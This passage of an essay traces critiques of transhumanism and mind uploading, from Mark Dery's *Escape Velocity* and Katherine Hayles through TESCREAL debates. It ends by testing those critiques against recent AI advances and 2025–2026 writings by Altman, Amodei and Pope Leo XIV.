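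Hutchins also answered the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following a rule book to produce Chinese replies that he couldn't understand, and concluded that computers don't understand anything either. Hutchins replied that the whole room knows Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Hayles calls this an excellent response, but it is awkward for her to endorse. If a man, some baskets of symbols and a rule book can together understand Chinese, then understanding doesn't have to take place in a brain, and Moravec's claim that a mind could be moved into a computer requires very little more than that.

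### What Dery thought would be lost

In a passage from *Escape Velocity* that Rheingold reproduces, Dery tells readers to assume that the mind could be distilled from the body, then imagines waking up to find that "an ineffable something had gotten lost in translation". His example is Gabe, a character in Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners*, who is roaming through cyberspace and can't remember what having a body feels like. Gabe wants to scream, but "he had nothing to scream with". The uploaded husband in Platt's *The Silicon Man* is in a similar position.

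Dery conflates two worries here. If uploading loses something ineffable, the uploaded person might never notice the loss. Gabe does notice, and he is conscious and still recognizably Gabe. His mind has left his body, and he hates being without one. That is a good reason to give uploaded people decent bodies, as Moravec does. Platt's character has a further grievance that no robot body would settle, because he never agreed to the operation.

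Dery also asked whether machines could improve the body as enthusiasts promised. The Australian performance artist Stelarc wired himself to machines and declared the human body obsolete. Dery consulted Richard Restak, a neuropsychiatrist at George Washington University, who called Stelarc's ideas pathological. When Lovink objected to this psychoanalyzing, Dery replied that he had mainly wanted to know whether Stelarc's proposed upgrades were feasible. He believed no other critic had checked this, and he said Restak had rebutted the proposals on technical and medical grounds.

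Asking a doctor was sensible, but Restak's opinion has limited use here because it concerned additions to a living body rather than a mind without one, and a mid-1990s judgment about feasibility can go out of date. Stelarc isn't a clear case of wanting to escape the body either. In Rhizome's *An Interview With STELARC*, he describes a body "connected with other bodies in other places" in a structure where intelligence is distributed, a view much like Hayles's.

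Dery's political objection to Stelarc holds up better. Stelarc wanted audiences to take his performances as research, free of social or political meaning, but Dery thought this was impossible. The final chapter of *Escape Velocity* treats the body as a battleground over abortion rights, fetal tissue and AIDS treatment, and Dery told Lovink that "a politics of posthumanism" was needed. He had in mind people on the lower level of a two-tiered society, whose prospects Moravec had dismissed as largely irrelevant.

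Hayles shared some of this concern. She criticized *Mondo 2000* for writing as though everyone were becoming posthuman when the change affected only a small fraction of humanity. She cited a popular statistic that 70 percent of people had never made a telephone call. She still thought the subject urgent because the new way of thinking was most advanced where power was concentrated, including at the Pentagon.

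Hayles mostly wanted people to think differently about the self, and Murphy's main criticism is that she says too little about political agency. For example, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued that people must never hand judgment over to machines, and Hayles replied that, in the posthuman view, conscious agency was never "in control." She did say that this view needs a place for agency and choice, but without a clearer account of them it is hard to know whom to hold responsible under Dery's politics.

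The two critics also differ on religion. Hayles mainly blames Platonic abstraction and liberal individualism, and gives religion a smaller role. She does discuss the "Catholic Turing Test", an installation at a 1993 computer trade show where visitors could kneel on a bench and confess by choosing options on a screen. She calls such holdovers skeuomorphs, design features that have lost their function but make a new thing feel familiar, like the fake stitching molded into the vinyl dashboard of her Toyota. If the religious imagery around uploading is also a skeuomorph, it may help people accept the idea without driving it. That would count against Noble's argument and weaken Dery's comparison with the rapture.

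### If functionalism is true

More replied to Davis that transhumanist views "cohere well with mainstream functionalism". Functionalists think a state is mental because of the role it plays. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain causes wincing, worry and attempts to get away. Anything that played the same role in the same kind of system would be pain, whatever it was made of. Someone who accepts this can believe in uploading without believing in a soul separable from matter or sharing the Gnostics' contempt for matter. More is right to claim only that the views cohere, because functionalism is compatible with uploading but doesn't show that anyone could do it or that the patient would survive it.

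More called his opponents "New Mysterians", but not every doubt about uploading is mystical. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and complained that Moravec had ignored the alternatives to his own view. Penrose described three positions, and each predicts a different result for the surgeon's button:

| Position | What would happen to the patient |
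|---|---|
| Thinking is computation, whatever does the computing (Moravec) | The patient feels no difference and remains conscious |
| A computer could simulate the brain, but the simulation would not be conscious (Searle) | The patient reports no difference while awareness drains away |
| Some of the brain's activity cannot be computed (Penrose) | The program cannot match the tissue, and the operation fails |

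Searle's case is the frightening one because pressing the button wouldn't reveal it. The program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient says what he would have said anyway. Penrose worried that a volunteer's awareness could fade this way, leaving less and less of the person to notice.

A functionalist would answer that nothing is lost if the program does everything the tissue did. But that answer follows from functionalism, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

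If the functionalists are right, Searle's objection fails, but they can still accept another point from Hayles. She argues that thought depends "for its specificities on the embodied form enacting it". If a racing heart is part of how fear works, a program that copies only the brain leaves something out. The surgeon would have to copy or replace the relevant parts of the body as well. That makes uploading harder but not impossible, and it suggests that a mind in a very different body would gradually become a different mind. Moravec expected this. He thought that people running at a thousand times their old speed would have to alter their capacity for boredom almost immediately.

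The problem of copies also remains. Functionalists can say that a backup has a mind just like the patient's, but this doesn't settle whether the patient has survived. If the surgeon starts two copies, both will remember lying on the table, but they can't both be the one person who lay there. Moravec calls them two "versions of you" and doesn't pursue the problem further.

Dery's questions about consent and about who gets left behind don't depend on any theory of mind. If anything, they are more serious if functionalism is true, because people who couldn't afford the operation would be missing something real.

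### Whether Hayles used Dery

Hayles published three years after Dery and wrote about many of the same things, including Moravec, *Mondo 2000* and the circle around Toffler and Gingrich. Her references give no sign that she drew on him. A note to her first chapter lists important works on the posthuman in cultural studies, among them books by Allucquère Rosanne Stone, Scott Bukatman and Anne Balsamo, but not *Escape Velocity*. Dery does not appear in the notes to the other ten chapters or in the index.

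This doesn't suggest a snub. Hayles had been publishing parts of her book as articles since 1990, so some of her argument is older than *Escape Velocity*. She and Dery had also read some of the same work, such as O.B. Hardison's *Disappearing Through the Skylight*, and she contributed a skeptical commentary to *Feed* before Davis had his column there. Since they followed the same scene, they could easily have reached similar conclusions separately.

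## Later critics, their use of Dery, and AI today

Unlike Hayles, Ben Goertzel certainly read Dery. In the August 1996 post that described the Moravec interview, he told the extropians' mailing list that he had just used *Escape Velocity* as a textbook in a course on future computing technology at Rutgers University. He had first heard of the extropians from the book. He called Dery's attitude "much like mine", though he was keener than Dery on uploading.

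### Two transhumanists who used Dery

Four years later, in *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel retold the exchange with Moravec, naming Dery but not the book. He wanted most of the technology the extropians wanted, so he aimed his criticism at their politics. His friend Sasha Chislenko, a programmer who had escaped from the Soviet Union, once told him, only half joking, that air should be metered and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Goertzel wrote that in person Chislenko was unfailingly kind and gave his ideas away. Goertzel had also asked the mailing list whether compassion might be an ethical universal. He got some abuse and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and then everyone returned to their earlier discussion.

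Goertzel compared the movement to a religion because he thought it offered certainty, rather than the escape from death that Dery saw in it. He thought this certainty came as a relief to clever people who found everyday life confusing. He was thinking mainly of Chislenko and warned against generalizing from one man. He also saw the same rigidity in Marxism and militant atheism, so "religious" in his essay means little more than "dogmatic".

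James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist, cited *Escape Velocity* in 2002, giving its date as 1997. He credited Dery with the phrase "body-loathing" but did not mention the ejector seat. A few pages later he quoted Moravec's "largely irrelevant" reply, citing Goertzel's essay. The remark had passed from Dery to Goertzel to Hughes and was no longer credited to Dery's book.

Hughes also called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture", an idea he credited to John Bozeman, although the term sounds like Dery's. Similar wording is evidently poor evidence of influence, even in an author who, like Hughes, listed Dery's book in his bibliography.

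### Scholars of religion

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), a historian of Jewish thought, makes the comparison more systematically. She describes transhumanism as a hybrid that puts religious hopes into secular language and treats technology as a means of salvation. Unlike Dery, she separates people who want better drugs, gene therapy and slower ageing from those who want to live forever in computers. She calls the first project "straightforwardly secular" and the second apocalyptic. This distinction improves on Dery's account, because his ejector seat metaphor does not fit people trying to cure Alzheimer's disease.

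Her best historical evidence is the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Thirty years earlier he had published *Religion without Revelation*, and he described his evolutionary humanism in openly religious terms. Huxley therefore welcomed the comparison that Max More later rejected, though More could adopt the word without accepting the rest of Huxley's philosophy.

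Tirosh-Samuelson is less convincing when she argues that transhumanism "functions as a religion" by all measures. She admits that this depends on the definition of religion, then lists shared features such as the pursuit of improvement, the wish to end poverty and sickness, and the belief that the future will be better than the past. Most of these are also features of secular work such as public health. She expects transhumanist rituals to develop eventually, which suggests that the movement did not yet meet at least one measure of a religion.

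The religion scholar Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, used a narrower test than Dery's. He identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI. Dery's looser idea of eschatology covered both Moravec and Vinge. Moravec fits Geraci's description quite well, but Vinge fits it badly because he thought nobody could predict what would follow the Singularity, which makes it hard to promise a heavenly world.

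Geraci's later *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* also made a causal claim, that belief in uploading results from pervasive "Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". Some of his evidence comes from Japan, which provides a cross-cultural comparison that Noble's book lacked. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that Shinto priests consecrated early industrial robots and that Japanese engineers enthusiastically gave robots human bodies, while American engineers tended to avoid the human form. Geraci connects this with Japanese religious traditions that do not separate mind from body. The contrast is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence now that Tesla and other American companies have spent heavily on humanoid robots without a comparable change in religion.

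Tirosh-Samuelson's references don't include Dery, Noble or Davis. She may still have read them, because she also discusses Hayles's book at some length without listing it. The theologian DeLashmutt (2006) made a similar case about Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*. He cited Hayles and the *Wired* profile of Moravec, but not Dery, Noble or Davis. The simplest explanation is that several people read Moravec, noticed the religious language he made little effort to hide, and wrote about it separately.

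Some recent writers name predecessors other than Dery. An essay from the Social Science Research Council presents AI as the latest stage of Noble's "religion of technology", and Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) starts from Geraci's work. Sherbert's *Transhumanism* (2024), a dissertation at York University in Toronto, draws on Noble and the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

Dery said that the promise of deliverance distracts people from politics but did not explain very clearly how. Sherbert's concern about forecasters who present the Singularity as inevitable helps explain it. If people accept that nobody can stop or redirect a technology, they have no reason to debate whether they want it, and the forecast helps bring about what it predicts. Someone who dreads the Singularity but considers it unavoidable may give up on politics as completely as someone who hopes to be saved by it.

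### Hughes's two inheritances

A decade after his first survey, Hughes (2012) accepted much of the religious comparison in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. He no longer cited Dery. In his account, people had always wanted longer lives and a just society, and religions promised both through divine action. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and William Godwin proposed to achieve them through science and political reform instead. Transhumanists inherited the Enlightenment program and some of the older expectation that everything would change at once.

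Hughes sees that expectation mostly in singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman machine intelligence will abruptly transform the world and that people should prepare for it or bring it about. He contrasts its followers with the "technoprogressives", who want safety regulation and universal access to new medical technologies. Hughes is a technoprogressive, so the division favors his own side. But he does identify a group that Dery's critique doesn't fit, transhumanists who focus on policy questions such as health insurance.

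He also had survey data from the World Transhumanist Association. In 2007, more than nine in ten respondents said they expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. This shows that few of them were religious in the ordinary sense, but it does little to answer Dery, who thought they had given technology the role that others gave to God. The political results are a bigger problem for him. Across surveys from 2003 to 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, so people could evidently believe in radical technology without trusting the market to solve everything else.

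According to Hughes, the libertarians and singularitarians won control of the association soon afterwards, helped by money from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel was also the main backer of the Singularity Institute, which had grown out of a mailing list run by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 Goertzel had described Yudkowsky as one of the more interesting young extropians.

### The billionaires arrive

The science journalist Adam Becker had followed these ideas for years and thought they were bad but had little influence. In Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, an interview about his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), he said he changed his mind about their influence because "tech billionaires took this stuff seriously" and began to fund it. Dery's test was how seriously powerful people took the prophets, and by that test the extropians' successors were much more worrying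 than the extropians.

Becker traces the "ideology of technological salvation" to early and mid-twentieth-century science fiction and to Christian apocalyptic movements. His explanation of its appeal is almost the opposite of Dery's. Dery thought that belief in deliverance led people to neglect social problems. Becker thinks the billionaires already knew what they wanted to do, and that they use the ideology to excuse it and to see themselves as heroes. If he is right, refuting their forecasts would not change their conduct much. His other complaint, that there is "no democratic accountability", would then matter more, and it would apply even if every forecast came true.

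Becker's discussion of Mars comes close to testing Dery's ejector seat metaphor literally. Elon Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050, partly as a refuge in case an asteroid hits Earth. Becker replies that Earth was still a nicer place than Mars after the impact that killed the dinosaurs. By that comparison, people who fled to Mars would be worse off than if they had stayed on Earth.

*The penalty of Adams*, by the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković (2026), is an openly hostile review of Becker's book. Ćirković fairly objects that any Mars settlement would depend on supplies from Earth at first, and that Becker judges the whole project by its earliest stage. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation of the companies trying to build it. Nobody, he says, should fear vampires or witches. But people can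 do harm in pursuit of something that doesn't exist. Witch hunts killed tens of thousands of people, and a company can waste money, use up electricity and accumulate power while pursuing something it will never achieve. Becker would be contradicting himself only if he wanted protection from the superintelligence itself.

Ćirković makes a more useful objection to another of Becker's claims, that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions" and that technology can't heal the world. He cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world", which he thinks covers social solutions too. The definition fits tools such as plows better than social solutions such as tax laws. Still, Becker separates social problems from technical ones too sharply. Smoke from traditional cookstoves is a major cause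 of indoor air pollution, and solving that problem requires cleaner stoves that work and that people can afford and want to use.

### One creed or seven

The cookstoves come from Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk* about another recent version of the critique. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres invented the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven movements. Three are transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. The others are:

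- cosmism, which Brennan treats as nearly the same thing as extropianism;
- rationalism, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for the best ways of helping others;
- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres, a former transhumanist, calls the bundle a new secular religion whose followers intend to build heaven themselves. Much of that could have come from Dery. Torres's larger addition is an attack on Nick Bostrom's argument about numbers. The musician and writer R.U. Sirius quotes that argument in his introduction to an interview with Torres, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023).

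If there is a 1 percent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would save 10³⁰ lives on average. Bostrom gives a lower figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives (10²⁰), but either number far exceeds the eight billion people alive today.

Moravec had told Dery that what mattered was "what's left over". Bostrom's calculation gives a reason to think so, and calling it religious does not answer it. A critic could argue that we owe nothing to people who may never exist, or that we should not base decisions on such tiny probabilities. Brennan notes that philosophers within these movements often treat such arguments as paradoxes and try to avoid their conclusions. Most people who worry about AI do not need the calculation, because they think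 the danger is large and close.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. TESCREAL is therefore a reasonable name for the shared background to these arguments, but it doesn't reliably indicate what any one person in them believes.

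Torres softened some of these claims in the interview. When Sirius doubted that Silicon Valley executives believed in the whole bundle, Torres agreed that many would not even use the word "transhumanism", but had a "strong suspicion" that its ideas were "the water that these people swim in". Torres also accepted that transhumanists varied, mentioned Hughes, and said the label was meant for the worst and most influential parts. Sirius had co-founded *Mondo 2000*, which Dery had criticized. The interview appeared in a magazine led by Goertzel, who had helped to spread Dery's criticism. Torres, whose critique succeeded Dery's, had placed Goertzel at the center of the bundle, but Sirius defended him as a humanist.

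Brennan answers the charge of secular religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so. Brennan answers the charge of neglecting the present by pointing to people who both work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. The generosity of a few people does not show how the ideas affect everyone else, but Dery offered no comparable evidence for his side.

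Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress altogether, quoting a call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and asks what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That charge does not apply to Dery, who was not opposed to technology.

### What the machines have changed

In the 2023 interview, Torres saw no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to artificial general intelligence, and Sirius repeated the physicist Michio Kaku's description of ChatGPT as a glorified tape recorder. That description is now untenable, because as of December 2026 AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That month, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported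 in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Critics can no longer treat advanced machine intelligence as only a story told out of fear of death.

The forecasters' record is mixed. Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010, but they did not arrive. In a 2002 poll that Hughes reports, extropians on average expected the next radical transformation of humanity in 2017. No such transformation happened that year, though Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030 and is still open.

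None of this shows that uploading would work. Language models learned mostly from text, and nobody had to scan a brain to build them. Their success supports the idea that machines can do intellectual work, but it doesn't settle whether a copied person would be conscious or the same person, and a machine that proves theorems doesn't bring anyone salvation. If anything, Dery's question about the people at the bottom of the economic ladder has become more practical, since companies can now sell the machines he asked about.

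### Dery's questions put to three recent texts

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He announces that "the takeoff has started" and expects intelligence and energy to become enormously abundant in the 2030s. He promises a mild form of deliverance, in which people still love their families and swim in lakes, and he doesn't promise resurrection. He says that society should set the broad limits within which people use AI and that no person, company or country should have too much control over it. He says much less about how society would set those limits, or what would happen if a company disagreed.

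Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but argues that the world will get rich so quickly that governments will be able to consider policies they could never afford before. That may be true, but people who lose their work early would have to wait for that wealth, and for policies nobody has yet chosen. Dery's complaint fits this passage better than it fits most of what the extropians wrote, because Altman is in a position to help cause the unemployment.

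In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes laws that would require the companies building the most powerful models to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike More's extropians, who wanted to remove political limits, Amodei is asking for some. His proposals contain no promise of deliverance, and they are hard to square with the idea that believers in transformative AI lose interest in politics.

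It is harder to say who would decide. Amodei would give the government a veto, but he runs a company and is proposing rules for his own industry, and he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The proposed measures concern dangerous models and would not address who gets the profits or what happens to people whose jobs disappear, so half of Dery's question to Moravec would remain unanswered even if Congress passed all of them.

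Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He believes in deliverance but does not expect computers to provide it. In October he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice. According to Catholic World News, he also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

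This is much closer to Dery's "noisy, dirty here and now" than Altman's essay is, and it comes from the head of a church that teaches the Second Coming. Popes have written about wages and working conditions since 1891 without giving up belief in an afterlife. An eschatology can evidently coexist with a close interest in labor law, so a critic who finds one in a text about AI still has to check what its author proposes to do about the present.
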